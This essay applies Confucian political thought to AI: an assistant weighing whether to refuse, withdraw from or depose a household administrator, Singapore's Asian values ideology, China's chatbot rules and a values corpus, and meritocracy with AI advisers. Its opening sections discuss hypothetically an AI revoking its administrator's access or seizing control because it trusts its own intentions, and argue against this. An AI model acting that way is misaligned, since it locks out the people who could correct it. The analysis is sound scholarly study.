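A machine could at most fill the role in the first rule. If its designer makes obedience conditional and the condition fails, the machine no longer has to obey, but it does not gain permission to depose anyone. That permission would need a separate rule, which Mencius gives only to people with a special standing. This is a further reason to agree with JeeLoo Liu that robots should not have family bonds, since an assistant counted as family might claim the rights of kin.

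Suppose the family has made the grandfather the assistant's administrator, which gives him functional authority over it. He tells it to email the adult education centre in his daughter-in-law's name, saying she is giving up her class. The assistant could refuse to send the email. It could stop managing the calendar and hand it back to the family. Or it could cancel the grandfather's access and make the daughter-in-law the administrator.

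The assistant can refuse because the email is a lie in somebody else's name, without judging whether the grandfather is fit to be administrator. It can keep ordering his groceries.

Withdrawing requires a judgment about the whole relationship, and it can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Mencius asked a governor whose people were starving whether a herdsman who cannot find pasture for another man's cattle should return them to their owner or stand by and watch them die. By this reasoning, an assistant that gives up a task should return it in working order, especially if the task is managing a calendar that holds a grandfather's medicine reminders. Mencius himself spent three nights near the border after resigning, hoping the king would change and recall him.

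A machine's resignation also differs from a minister's. A minister who resigned gave up his salary and perhaps his land, which proved he was serious, whereas software gives up nothing. His departure also left the ruler with only one fewer adviser. If a model serving a million homes withdrew from all of them on the same day, it would exercise a power that no minister of Mencius's time had.

To remove the grandfather, the assistant would have to judge both that he has lost his authority and that the assistant is the right one to take it from him. Mencius separates these two questions in his answer about Yan, and a machine that answers the first correctly may still have no answer to the second.

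### Who decides that authority has failed

Under conditional authority, a machine's duty to obey lapses in stated circumstances. If the machine itself decides when those circumstances have arrived, the harm from a mistake depends on what it does next. If it wrongly refuses to send an email, the grandfather can send it himself or complain to the manufacturer, but wrongly removing him from authority locks out the person most likely to correct the mistake.

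An assistant that removes administrators for abusing their position could easily make more wrong removals than right ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 administrators abuse their position badly enough to forfeit it. If the assistant recognises 95 of them and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of the rest, it would remove 95 abusers and 999 innocent people, so more than nine in ten removals would be wrong.

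The passage most useful to a machine that wanted to take control concerns Yi Yin, a minister who helped Tang found the Shang dynasty. When Tang's heir Tai Jia overturned the laws, Yi Yin banished him for three years and restored him once he had reformed. Asked whether other worthy ministers may banish their rulers, Mencius says they may if they have Yi Yin's purpose, and that otherwise it is usurpation. He gives no way for anyone else to check a minister's purpose. In 189 CE the warlord Dong Zhuo cited Yi Yin when he deposed one young emperor and enthroned an even younger one he could control. Dong Zhuo was presumably lying, but a machine that sincerely believed in its good intentions would pass this test just as easily.

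If an assistant runs a home well for years, everyone may start bringing their disputes to it instead of to the grandfather, as litigants went to Shun. Mencius would say this doesn't make it the rightful head of the household, because Shun also needed the sitting ruler to recommend him, and he left the capital rather than press his claim. Tiwald adds that a would-be usurper may not rely on a guess that the people would love him once he had the throne. A machine that took over because it predicted a happier household would be relying on that kind of guess.

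Besides refusing, the assistant can tell the daughter-in-law about the email and leave her and the other adults to decide whether the grandfather should remain administrator. Like the people in Mencius, it would be giving evidence to those who have the standing to act. But Yuan Xuan's case shows that an accusation can also make a quarrel much worse.

Mencius allowed ministers to leave, however, but did not extend that permission to families. He praised Shun for his devotion to a terrible father, and the *Baihutong* later allowed a wife to leave only in extreme cases. An assistant that followed these texts could resign from the grandfather's service, while his daughter-in-law would have to stay. The assistant would help her much more by staying and refusing to send the email.

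## Confucian language in the service of authoritarian government

The Mencius contains both warnings to kings and a defence of rule by those who work with their minds, so a government that wants Confucian support can quote the defence and omit the warnings. Singapore's leaders did something like this in the 1980s and 1990s. The Asian values debate that followed is the closest precedent for the fear that Confucian AI would make authoritarian rule look respectable.

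### Singapore's national ideology

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, and Lee Kuan Yew was its prime minister until 1990. About three-quarters of Singaporeans are Chinese, and most of the rest are Malay or Indian. In 1984 the government introduced Religious Knowledge as a school subject to teach moral values. The options covered Christianity, Islam, Buddhism, Hinduism and Sikhism, according to an official account quoted by Boeddhistisch Dagblad, a Dutch Buddhist news site. Confucian Ethics began as a pilot, in Chinese at 15 schools and in English at 18, and reached all schools in 1986, though pupils could still choose to study the Bible instead.

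In October 1988 Goh Chok Tong, then deputy prime minister, proposed a national ideology for all Singaporeans. According to the National Library Board (2004), he feared that they were picking up individualism from the West and that this would damage social cohesion, economic growth and national survival. *Confucianism and Nation Building in Singapore* (Chwee Huat, 1989) describes similar warnings from political leaders against "alien values". President Wee Kim Wee then proposed four core values, beginning with society above self. *Singapore Seeks To Define its Religious Future* (Hinduism Today, 1989) reported that Lee Hsien Loong, the trade minister, denied that this was Confucianism by another name. He had good reason to deny it, since Malay and Indian citizens were unlikely to accept a Chinese philosophy as their national ideology.

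The government later renamed the ideology "Shared Values", as National Archives of Singapore's *Our Shared Values* records, and put a white paper before parliament in January 1991. Parliament changed two of the five values:

| White paper | Final version |
|---|---|
| Nation before community and society above self | unchanged |
| Family as the basic unit of society | unchanged |
| Regard and community support for the individual | Community support and respect for the individual |
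| Consensus instead of contention | Consensus not conflict |
| Racial and religious harmony | unchanged |

Some members had objected that "contention" could imply the suppression of debate. The new wording allowed debate as long as it was constructive and ended in consensus. Yan Ying, who compared harmony to a stew, would probably not have been satisfied, because a citizen who still disagreed at the end would have fallen short of the value.

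The third value shows that the list went beyond duties to the state, and the white paper said that nobody should lightly encroach on individual rights. But Tan argues that the paper also disparaged those rights as a threat to national interests, whereas a Confucian view supports rights grounded in equal human dignity. The drafting committee left out democracy because it wanted values about the individual and society, not political ones. The list therefore taught citizens their duties to the nation without covering what they might do if its government failed them.

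The closest thing to an answer was an appeal to trust. The Taipei Times (2013) quotes Lee Hsien Loong's view that the Confucian ideal of "government by honorable men" is still relevant to Singapore. Such men have a duty to do right by those below them, but the ideal lacks Mencius's warning about the consequences of neglecting that duty.

### Asian values abroad

In 1993 Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for the United Nations' World Conference on Human Rights. In the *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia*, usually known as the *Bangkok Declaration*, they agreed that human rights are universal but asked the world to bear in mind "national and regional particularities". They also opposed using human rights as an instrument of political pressure. These positions did not depend on Confucianism, and many of the governments at the meeting ruled countries with no Confucian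 history.

Lee Kuan Yew made the best-known case for Asian values the following year, in an interview with the journalist Fareed Zakaria, *Culture Is Destiny* (Zakaria, 1994). He told Americans not to impose their system on societies where it would not work. He said that East Asians see the individual as part of a family, and that their governments do not try to provide what families provide best. He thought freedom could exist only in an orderly state, and defended a law that let police demand a urine test from anyone who seemed to be on drugs. But he admired how openly Americans argued and how accountable their officials were, and he denied that there was a single Asian model.

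Lee also doubted that one vote per person was the best system. He would have preferred to give every man over 40 with a family a second vote, because such a man would also be voting on behalf of his children, and to remove it at about 60. In a three-generation household, the father might then have two votes and the grandfather only one. This is an odd result for a champion of filial piety, and it suggests that Lee was thinking more about who would vote cautiously than about Confucian teaching.

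Zakaria was sceptical. If Confucianism explained East Asia's boom, he asked, did it also explain the four centuries of stagnation before it? Earlier scholars, most famously Max Weber, had thought it did. At the end of the interview, Lee gave Zakaria three pages from a book by an American, John Fairbank, to show how alien Confucian culture was to the West.

### The replies

Kim Dae Jung, a South Korean opposition leader whom a military court had once sentenced to death, answered Lee the same year in *Is Culture Destiny?* (Kim, 1994). He called Lee's view of Asian culture "self-serving". He wrote that Asian governments did not leave families alone, since South Korea required every household to attend monthly neighbourhood meetings and Singapore regulated chewing gum. He also cited Mencius on overthrowing bad kings, the boards of censors that checked emperors and officials, and the scholars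 who died for remonstrating.

Lee and Kim both quoted the Confucian maxim that people should cultivate themselves, put their families in order, govern the state well and bring peace to the world. Lee understood it as a lesson in self-reliance, since governments come and go but families endure. Kim took it to mean that a ruling elite has a moral obligation to bring about peace. Each man emphasised the part that suited him, and the maxim supports both readings because it begins with the individual and ends with the world.

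Kim, whom South Koreans elected president in 1997, was also selective about history. He credited the Qin dynasty with treating everyone fairly under the law, although Confucians remembered it as a Legalist tyranny. He also said that Mencius gave the people a right to rebel, which Tiwald doubts. These errors do not undermine his reply to Lee. To answer the claim that democracy was alien to Asia, Kim needed to show only that Asian traditions made demands on rulers, and the passages on remonstrance show that.

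In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen argues that the authoritarian reading left out much of what Confucius said. He quotes Confucius's advice to tell a prince the truth even if it offends him. He also cites the story of the stolen sheep, in which father and son cover for each other, to show that loyalty to family can conflict with obedience to the state. Singapore's first two values are listed together as if no such conflict could arise. In the sheep case, "society above self" seems to require the son to testify, the opposite of what Confucius said. The Legalist Han Fei used the same story to complain that a good son makes a bad subject, so the official ideology was closer to him than to Confucius on this point.

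Sen argued that nobody in the ancient world, Western or Asian, had the modern idea of equal freedom for all. He did not claim that Confucius was a democrat, but he doubted that Confucius was more authoritarian than Plato or St Augustine. He also rejected the use of anticolonial feeling against human rights. He pointed out that the people whose rights were in question were Asians, and that the West's guilt could not weaken their claims.

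In *Asian Values and Human Rights* (2000), the historian William Theodore de Bary argued that the Confucian idea of a person differs from Western individualism but could strengthen human rights. He drew on China's own experience of constitutionalism and community organisation. *The Chinese Tradition*, in the Washington Examiner, describes his belief in a "liberal" Confucian tradition. One of the critics he translated, the seventeenth-century scholar Huang Zongxi, accused emperors of treating the country as their private property and wanted schools to debate government policy in the emperor's presence. A syllabus that quoted Confucius accurately but left out Huang could still mislead pupils.

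### Four steps

The official use of Confucianism that these critics attacked can be broken into four steps:

1. A government selects the duties that people owe upward, to parents, officials and the nation.
2. It drops the duties owed downward, or keeps them as virtues that nobody can enforce.
3. It presents the result as the culture of a whole people.
4. It treats criticism of the result as foreign.

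The last step protects the other three from criticism. If a critic points out that the government has omitted Mencius, officials can answer that the critic has absorbed Western ideas, without discussing Mencius. Singapore took the first and third steps fairly clearly. It took the second only in part, since respect for the individual stayed on the list, and its warnings about Western individualism prepared for the fourth. The Bangkok governments did something similar by appealing to regional "particularities", without invoking Confucian duties.

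Survey research offers some support for the third step and shows that Lee was not inventing the attitudes he described. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) cites the political scientist Doh Chull Shin, who analysed the Asian Barometer Survey and found that most East Asians in countries with a Confucian tradition leaned towards "paternalistic meritocracy", put economic well-being before freedom and defined democracy more by its results than by its procedures.

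But not everyone in a Confucian country shares the majority's attitudes, and those attitudes need not come from Confucianism. To show that they do, researchers would have to compare people of similar age, education and income within a country and find that the more Confucian ones are less democratic. They would also have to allow for decades of official teaching. A country's heritage alone predicts little. Fung and Etienne note that the Japanese trust their government less than people in many EU countries do, despite Japan's Buddhist and Confucian background. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies while still Confucian.

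### China's rules for generative AI

China's rules on AI contain the first of these steps, but they draw little on Confucius. The main rules for chatbots open to the public, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination on grounds including sex and age, a requirement that could be cited against the *Nei Ze*'s rules for daughters-in-law.

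A national standards committee added tests in February 2024. A provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of those sampled. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. The model must therefore give acceptable answers on politics rather than stay silent. A national standard developed from the committee's document took effect in November 2025. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in force since January 2026 added an article on AI and an explicit commitment to the leadership of the Communist Party.

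In 2012 the Chinese Communist Party announced twelve core socialist values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Harmony, integrity and friendship resemble Confucian values, but filial piety and loyalty to a ruler are missing, and equality conflicts with the hierarchy in the *Book of Rites*. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has nevertheless said that the core socialist values should draw on traditional Chinese culture, so the link to Confucianism does not come entirely from foreign commentators.

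Party rule explains the restrictions on chatbots better than Confucianism does. Chen Duxiu, who helped found the Party, wanted to discard the Three Bonds, and in the 1970s Mao's government ran a campaign against Confucius while controlling speech at least as tightly as the government does now. The government therefore does not need Confucian ideas to censor chatbots, though they may help it explain the censorship to people who no longer find Marxism persuasive.

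### Harmony and trustworthiness

In 2019 an expert committee under China's science ministry published eight principles for AI, the first of which is "harmony and friendship". The European Union's expert group listed seven requirements the same year, including human oversight and accountability. Fung and Etienne trace the European list to the Enlightenment and the Chinese list to the Confucian ideal of harmony, which they describe as controlling extreme passions to avoid conflict.

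This explanation is theirs, not the committee's. Harmony and friendship are two of the twelve core socialist values, and President Hu Jintao made a "harmonious society" a Party goal in the 2000s, so the committee could have taken both words from ordinary official language. The definition also fits *tong* (sameness or mere agreement) better than *he* (harmony among things that differ), since Yan Ying recommended contradicting the duke.

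Fung and Etienne go further on privacy. In China, they write, the law protects personal data from companies but leaves the state with full access to it. They believe that citizens readily accept this, as children accept that their parents may see their information, and they connect this acceptance to a Confucian tradition of trusting the heads of state and family. Here scholars, rather than the government, present a policy as the culture of a whole people. They also mention economic growth and the handling of Covid-19, which could explain trust in the state without any appeal to Confucianism.

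Their figures on attitudes to AI are another reason for caution. In a 2020 Pew survey, 66 per cent of people in Taiwan and 65 per cent in Japan thought AI was good for society, compared with 37 per cent in France. But the figure was 67 per cent in India, which has no significant Confucian tradition.

The social credit system raises the same problem with the word "trustworthiness". In 2014 China's State Council published a plan to build the system by 2020. The plan's stated aims included a "harmonious socialist society" and the promotion of honesty as a traditional virtue. The system that emerged is a patchwork of company records, local experiments and blacklists, rather than the single score for every citizen that foreign reports often described. People who defy court orders to pay their debts, for example, may be unable to buy plane or high-speed train tickets. Much of this is ordinary administration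 that credit agencies and courts also carry out elsewhere.

The classical texts set a harder test for rulers. In *Analects* 12.7, Confucius tells a disciple that a government in difficulty should give up its weapons first and then its food, but never the people's trust. The 2014 plan also calls honesty in government the key to the whole system, because officials set an example. But a debtor who breaks a promise can lose the right to fly, and citizens have no comparable blacklist for a government that breaks its promises. Much as in Singapore, the ruler's duty to the people remains in the text, but its enforcement has weakened. *The Confucian Counsellor* calls Chinese surveillance "New Legalist", which describes this reliance on penalties better than "Confucian" does.

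### A corpus of Chinese values

Engineers need more detail than a rule that AI must uphold twelve values to decide what a model should say about surrogacy or a stolen sheep. *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) supplies this detail in 257,609 short rules, each a judgement on some kind of behaviour. Most of the team work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and AI safety institutes in Beijing. They divided the twelve core socialist values into 50 narrower ones and used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to extract rules from Chinese sources and label them. More than half the initial rules came from websites and about 3 per cent from *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper. Another 27 per cent came from two English-language collections, after the model had filtered out rules that did not suit the framework.

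Forty annotators then checked a sample of 36,000 rules, with two people checking each rule. They had to mark and rewrite any rule that violated "the Chinese value system". In one example from their instructions, the original rule approved of contributing ideas to a discussion about paying surrogate mothers. The replacement closes that discussion by stating that surrogacy is illegal and seriously unethical. Only 204 rules in the sample conflicted with the framework, but this number is a poor measure of how much dissent the process removed, because the model had already filtered the sources.

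The political rules praise communism, not Confucius. To test whether people and models recognised the corpus's values, Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write scenarios in which one option followed a C-VARC rule and another followed a contrasting rule from the English collections. On politics, the choice was between rules such as "Supporting communism is good" and "You should not be a communist". The percentages show how often each chose the C-VARC option:

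| Who chose | Politics |
|---|---|
| Five Chinese annotators, average | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 and Doubao 1.5 | 86% each |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | 47% each |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% |

The Chinese models agreed closely with the annotators, but five annotators cannot represent China, and their individual scores ranged from 68 to 96 per cent. All the models are now old. The test's options were also crude. Anyone unwilling to praise communism or condemn communists could choose only a distractor, which Qwen2.5-72B had also written.

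Outside politics, the corpus fits the critics' description less well. One rule under harmony holds that rulers should care for their people and not harm them, which is close to Mencius's view. Another requires respect for the elderly and care for the young, so the duties run in both directions. In a sample dilemma between a child's wishes and parental authority, the DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao models gave answers that favored the child, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer favored the parents. A single dilemma is weak evidence, but this result runs against the assumption that Chinese models defer to parents.

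The corpus can also change how models behave. For each of 5,000 training examples, a larger model wrote a question based on one of the values, with or without a specific C-VARC rule as a guide. The larger model then answered the question without seeing the rule, and a smaller model was trained on the question and answer. A small Qwen model scored 86.1 per cent on a Chinese test of moral judgment when the rules had guided the questions, and 83.1 per cent when they had not. A small Llama model scored 66.0 and 53.1 per cent. The rules determine the topics of the questions, but the larger model writes the answers, so a government that wanted to shape the smaller model's opinions would have to attend to the larger model at least as closely as to the rules.

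Wu and colleagues write that their framework does not cover all the values in Chinese society, but their instructions to annotators call it "the Chinese value system". A company that downloads the corpus may remember only that name, so the third step can happen without anyone deciding to take it.

| Step | Shared Values | Rules for generative AI | C-VARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties owed upward | nation and society come first | protect the state's image and stability | rules in favour of communism and patriotism |
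| Duties owed downward | respect for the individual, without a remedy | providers must protect users, but nothing on what the state owes | some rules on how rulers should act |
| Culture of a whole people | yes, across ethnic groups | values are socialist and national | yes in the instructions, no in the stated limits |
| Criticism as foreign | warnings about Western values | criticism mainly a threat to security | foreign rules filtered, many of them kept |

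Unlike ordinary training, a published corpus lets people object to specific wording. Singapore's members of parliament could object to "contention" because they could read it, and researchers can likewise search C-VARC for its rules on surrogacy or communism and dispute them. If a company teaches a model the same opinions through thousands of unpublished ratings, critics have no text to amend.

### Whether Confucian words are easier to misuse

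Defenders reply that any ethic can be misused, and the history supports this. The Bangkok governments used the language of rights to resist scrutiny, declaring that every country had the right to determine its own political system. A Chinese spokesman quoted by Sen said that individuals must put "the state's rights" before their own. One of China's eight principles for AI is that it be "safe and controllable", without specifying who should be safe or who should have control.

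The reply does not settle whether some words are easier to misuse than others. Suppose the city takes over the adult education centre, closes the evening classes and has a chatbot answer complaints. The daughter-in-law asks it how to object. If the chatbot tells her that harmony requires patience, she is in the wrong simply for objecting. She can cite Yan Ying's stew analogy, but officials will decide whether her criticism is constructive. If the chatbot tells her that the streets are unsafe at night, she can ask for the crime figures, though the police may refuse to release them. If she has a legal right to education, the city has to explain why that right does not apply to her, and she may be able to challenge the explanation in court.

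Rights are harder to misuse in this case because each right belongs to someone who can claim it. To turn a right against her, the city has to transfer it to somebody else, such as the taxpayers, and people may notice. To misuse Confucian duties, the city only has to leave some out. "Safety" is probably the easiest word to misuse, since the government often controls the evidence of danger and there is no classical literature on when rulers have abused the word.

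However, rights protect a citizen better than a saying of Mencius only if judges will enforce them. This applies to the rights in China's constitution, which promises freedom of speech in Article 35 and the right to criticise any state body or official in Article 41.

Confucian criticism is also harder to dismiss as foreign. *Asia in a state of Confucian*, Datta-Ray's review of de Bary's book, notes that the book finds Confucian roots for a demand by dissidents. Lee could not call Mencius, whom Kim quoted, a Western import as he could Locke. A chatbot trained on an official selection of Confucian texts would deprive the daughter-in-law of this answer by never mentioning it. Testers could look for the gap by asking the chatbot what citizens owe officials, what officials owe citizens, and what each side may do when the other fails. If it answers the first question at length but has no answer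 to the last, someone has chosen which Confucian teachings it learned.

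## Rule by the able and virtuous, with and without AI

Lee Kuan Yew's idea of giving fathers over 40 a second vote was a mild version of political meritocracy, government by people selected for ability and virtue rather than by equal votes. Philosophers who draw on Confucianism have proposed stronger versions. They usually begin with the faults of elections. *Introduction to The China Model* (Bell 2018) lists these as four tyrannies. Majorities can oppress minorities or vote for bad policies out of ignorance. A rich minority can buy influence. Voters nearly always put themselves ahead of foreigners and future generations, who have no vote. Competition for office can inflame conflicts that people might have settled quietly.

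### Three designs

Bell wants "democracy at the bottom, experimentation in the middle, and meritocracy at the top". Villagers elect their leaders, while higher officials are promoted based on examinations, their record in lower posts and their colleagues' opinion of their character. He recommends this for China because it is very large and has selected officials by merit for centuries. He thinks one party has to stay in power, because a rival that won an election could dismiss officials who had trained for decades.

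In *Meritocracy Is a Good Thing*, Bell describes how the Chinese Communist Party chose a secretary general for its Organization Department, which manages the party's officials. After a round of nominations, just over ten candidates sat a written examination, and the department displayed their papers in a corridor. Ministers, vice-ministers and professors then interviewed five of them in front of ordinary staff. Inspectors looked into the work and, above all, the virtue of the best three. A committee of twelve ministers voted on the final two, and the winner needed eight votes. Bell is impressed, though he heard the story from the minister who ran the department. The process looks rigorous, but nobody outside the party and the universities had any say.

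In *Against Political Equality*, the philosopher Tongdong Bai bases his "hybrid regime" on Mencius. He argues that ordinary people can tell whether they are satisfied with their government, but often can't tell which policies would satisfy them. He would therefore let voters run local affairs and elect a lower house to voice their satisfaction or discontent. An upper house would have more weight on matters that affect non-voters or the distant future. Legislators from the level below could choose its members, or candidates could pass examinations and then train in local posts. Bai would also reserve some seats for people with a record of service, such as scientists, retired officers and successful governors. He insists on human rights and the rule of law, which he says no Chinese regime has combined with such a system.

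Jiang Qing, a Confucian philosopher, proposes a legislature with three houses, which represent Heaven, history and the people. To join the House of Exemplary Persons, candidates nominated by scholars would take examinations on the Confucian classics and serve trial periods in administration. A direct descendant of Confucius would lead the House of the Nation, whose members would include religious representatives and descendants of sages and rulers. Choosing a leader by descent fits poorly with Confucius's own teaching, since he helped to change the meaning of *junzi* ("exemplary person") from someone of noble birth to someone of superior ability and virtue.

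| Design | Who selects | By what test | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | voters locally, senior officials higher up | examinations, past performance, peer review | voters locally; higher up, other officials, or term and age limits |
| Bai | voters for local government and the lower house; lower legislators, examiners or professional groups for the upper house | experience, examinations, record of service | voters in the lower house; upper-house members might leave after one term of six or eight years |
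| Jiang | scholars for one house, descent or religious standing for another, voters or occupational groups for the third | the classics and trial service; ancestry; popular support | voters, at most, in the House of the People |

Bell once favoured a meritocratic house, but came to think that an elected house would overshadow it, because voters grow attached to their power. In his review of Bell's *The China Model* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bai answers that Bell's design has the same weakness, because Bell would ask the people to approve the whole system in a referendum every 50 years or so, and they might refuse.

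### Corruption and removal

An able official may use that ability for private gain. Landa and Pevnick (2025), in *Political Meritocracy and Democracy*, observe that defenders of political meritocracy usually answer by adding virtue to the list of qualifications. They doubt that this works, since every candidate then has a reason to seem virtuous, and power may corrupt even the sincere ones. Bell also proposes a free press, an independent anti-corruption agency and higher salaries. Bai wants an upper house too large to form a single interest group, but admits it would still be easier to bribe than millions of voters and calls his answer imperfect.

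China's recent campaign against corruption raises a problem for the Confucian view. Bell (2018), in *Vertical Democratic Meritocracy in China*, credits its quick success mainly to fear and harsh punishment, the method of the Legalists. He thinks only moral education can make the success last. But if officials selected partly for virtue needed such strong deterrence, the selection process was not good at identifying virtue.

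Landa and Pevnick think the hardest problem is removing rulers. Everyone can see from an election how much support each side has, so a loser who refuses to leave office knows the danger. Without elections, opponents may have to start a revolt just to find out how many people agree with them. King Xuan had much the same problem judging popular support in Yan.

Bell relied on term limits, age limits and collective leadership to prevent this. In March 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. Bell conceded that year that recent developments were "not encouraging", but pointed out that elected politicians in countries such as Poland and Turkey also abused their power. Polish voters, however, replaced their government in 2023 without a revolt.

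His referendum was supposed to show that people outside the system consent to it, but it would not remove any particular leader. After Brexit he lost some of his faith that it would show even consent. He now suggests adding a multiple-choice test of voters' knowledge. If people who fail it lose their vote, the result will no longer show what everyone outside the system thinks. Bai's design handles discontent better because its lower house lets people express it regularly and in public, although that house cannot dismiss the upper house.

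### Inequality and respect

Political meritocracy may also wound the self-respect of people with less power. Its defenders can answer that everyone, including these people, will be better off under abler rulers. Landa and Pevnick note that this answer makes the question of equality depend on whether the selection works. Defenders can also say that everybody has an equal chance to compete. Elections are not perfectly equal either, since they make it hard for a shy but competent citizen to reach office.

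Bai relies heavily on people having an equal chance to compete. He argues that a hierarchy is acceptable if people can climb it, and quotes a Chinese poem about a farmhand who reaches the emperor's court by evening. But in a note he cites the historian Benjamin Elman's finding that a peasant would rarely, and probably never, rise that far in one lifetime.

Critics of Confucian hierarchy have more reason to worry about Bai's account of why some people should rule. He reads Mencius as saying that people become fully human by developing compassion and wisdom, so those who develop them further are greater human beings, and only they are fit to rule. This ranks people's worth as well as their positions. Bai also wants schools to teach citizens to respect their moral and intellectual superiors and to willingly give up any decision they are not competent to make. Even if an upper house had purely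 functional authority over legislation, people taught this lesson would probably defer to its members on other matters too.

### The party and the ideal

Critics also complain that China's government does not resemble the ideal. The National Interest's *Beijing Bull* argues that personal connections, corruption and factional fighting affect promotions, and Bell acknowledges this. He also lists corruption, inequality, abuses of power and religious repression in Tibet and Xinjiang among the problems that seem to have worsened while the party was becoming more meritocratic. He blames this partly on too little democracy and partly on too little meritocracy.

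In *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China?* (Bell and Zhang, 2025), Bell complains that critics compare the worst of China with the best that elections might achieve. His opponent, the legal scholar Qianfan Zhang, argues that elections are the best way to get good government and prevent abuse, so there is no need to choose between merit and democracy. Bell's complaint is reasonable, but his ideal requires one party to stay in power. That party can cite this requirement while ignoring the examinations, free speech and referendum that are also part of his ideal.

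### What a score can select

In *Meritocracy and the Tests of Virtue in Greek and Confucian Political Thought*, Tiwald and Reid (2024) quote the Tang dynasty minister Lu Zhi, who said that even the sages found it hard to identify the right people. An AI system might seem to make this easier, because it could read every candidate's examination papers, work reports and speeches, and rank thousands of people by a single score.

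How much this would achieve depends on how closely the score tracks the qualities that matter. The expected result is:

`gain = i × r`

Here `i` is how far the selected people's average score lies above the average for all candidates, measured in standard deviations. `r` is the correlation between the score and the quality, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), someone one standard deviation above average is ahead of about 84 per cent of people, and the top 1 per cent average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean.

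Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.5 with ability and 0.1 with virtue. The selected candidates will on average be 1.33 standard deviations above the mean in ability, but only 0.27 in virtue. If ability and virtue are jointly normal with the score, about 6 per cent of those selected will have less ability than the average candidate, and about 39 per cent will have less virtue.

Stricter selection hardly helps. Even if the state took only the top one in a million, the expected gain in virtue would be only about half a standard deviation. A larger gain would require a better measure of virtue, and an AI system cannot supply one without examples of virtuous officials to learn from. If senior officials provide the examples, the system will learn what they approve of, and it might then rank a flatterer like Liangqiu Ju above Yan Ying.

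These figures assume that candidates do nothing to raise their scores. If coaching adds the same number of points to everybody, the ranking stays the same. But some people will have better coaches or fewer scruples. Let `g` be the spread that coaching adds, as a multiple of the score's original spread, and let `c` be the correlation between coaching and the quality in question. If coaching is unrelated to the original score, the new correlation is:

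`r' = (r + g × c) / √(1 + g²)`

The table shows the expected gains when coaching adds as much spread as the score had before (`g` = 1). In the last row, less virtuous candidates use more coaching (`c` = −0.3 for virtue and 0 for ability).

| Coaching | Ability | Virtue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| Uneven, unrelated to ability or virtue | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Uneven, more common among the less virtuous | 0.94 | −0.38 |

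In the last case, the state would get more virtuous officials by choosing them at random. The correlations are invented, but the Han dynasty had a similar problem when it sought officials who were "filial and incorrupt". A later rhyme mocked recruits who had won the title of filial son while living apart from their fathers.

Even if nobody cheats, whatever helps people do well on the test may come with a hidden defect. For example, wealth might buy education but reduce empathy. Landa and Pevnick, who trace this problem to the philosopher David Estlund, reply that airline pilots might have hidden defects too, and nobody thinks this is a good reason to stop testing them. But an airline can compare its test results with pilots' safety records, whereas people disagree about what counts as good performance by a ruler.

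Bai is more hopeful about pretence. Mencius said that if warlords kept up a borrowed appearance of *ren* (humaneness) for long enough, nobody could be sure it would not become theirs. In the same way, a politician who pretends to be learned for years may end up learned. Someone who acts generously for twenty years could well become generous, but this is less likely for a candidate who has spent a month practising generous answers for a computer.

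### AI as adviser and as ruler

An AI adviser would disturb these designs least. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) argues that algorithms should assist political decision-makers, not replace them, since in a democracy the final decision belongs to the people. Governments already use some human experts this way. In Landa and Pevnick's example, the US Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost, and elected legislators decide whether to pass it.

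An adviser could also bring rulers information that they lack. *The Limits of Confucian Political Meritocracy* (2024) argues that existing Confucian proposals lack diverse knowledge and underestimate what elections contribute to it. An AI system could collect complaints from a whole country, but only if people dare to make them. Bell admits that restrictions on speech in China may stop people from giving their views. If people kept quiet, a model summarising their complaints would wrongly report that all was well.

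A more ambitious government might use such summaries instead of a lower house. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) concludes that this could not be more democratic than voting, because legitimacy depends on informed consent, which an AI-run process could not guarantee. Interpreters differ on what Mencius's view would be. If the people supply only evidence, as Tiwald thinks, a machine could in principle collect it more thoroughly than any king. But on Bai's reading, people must say for themselves whether they are satisfied, so a machine could not speak for them.

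Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans and more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. Chatbots were not yet in common use, so the answers may reflect people's opinions of politicians more than their opinions of AI.

Suppose the city that runs the adult education centre lets an AI system decide which evening classes to fund, and the system cuts the daughter-in-law's class. If an official had made the decision, she could have asked for the reasons and pressed the council to replace them. Experts can be hard to challenge too, but *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison by Bertsou and colleagues which suggests that AI can make it harder to understand public decisions, question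 them and hold anyone accountable for them. The council could switch the system off only if somebody there still knew how to allocate the money.

John Stuart Mill gave a similar warning that good despots keep their subjects incompetent by doing everything for them. Bai replies that citizens under his proposal would still run their own communities and elect a lower house. That reply would no longer work if AI took over those decisions too.

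### Who controls the machines

Bell and his co-author Pei Wang do not want machines to rule, and in *Just Hierarchy* they place humans above machines. They expect AI to cause only ethical dilemmas in the near future, but they think that keeping machines subordinate in the long term will take "a strong and capable pro-human organization" that represents the interests of most people.

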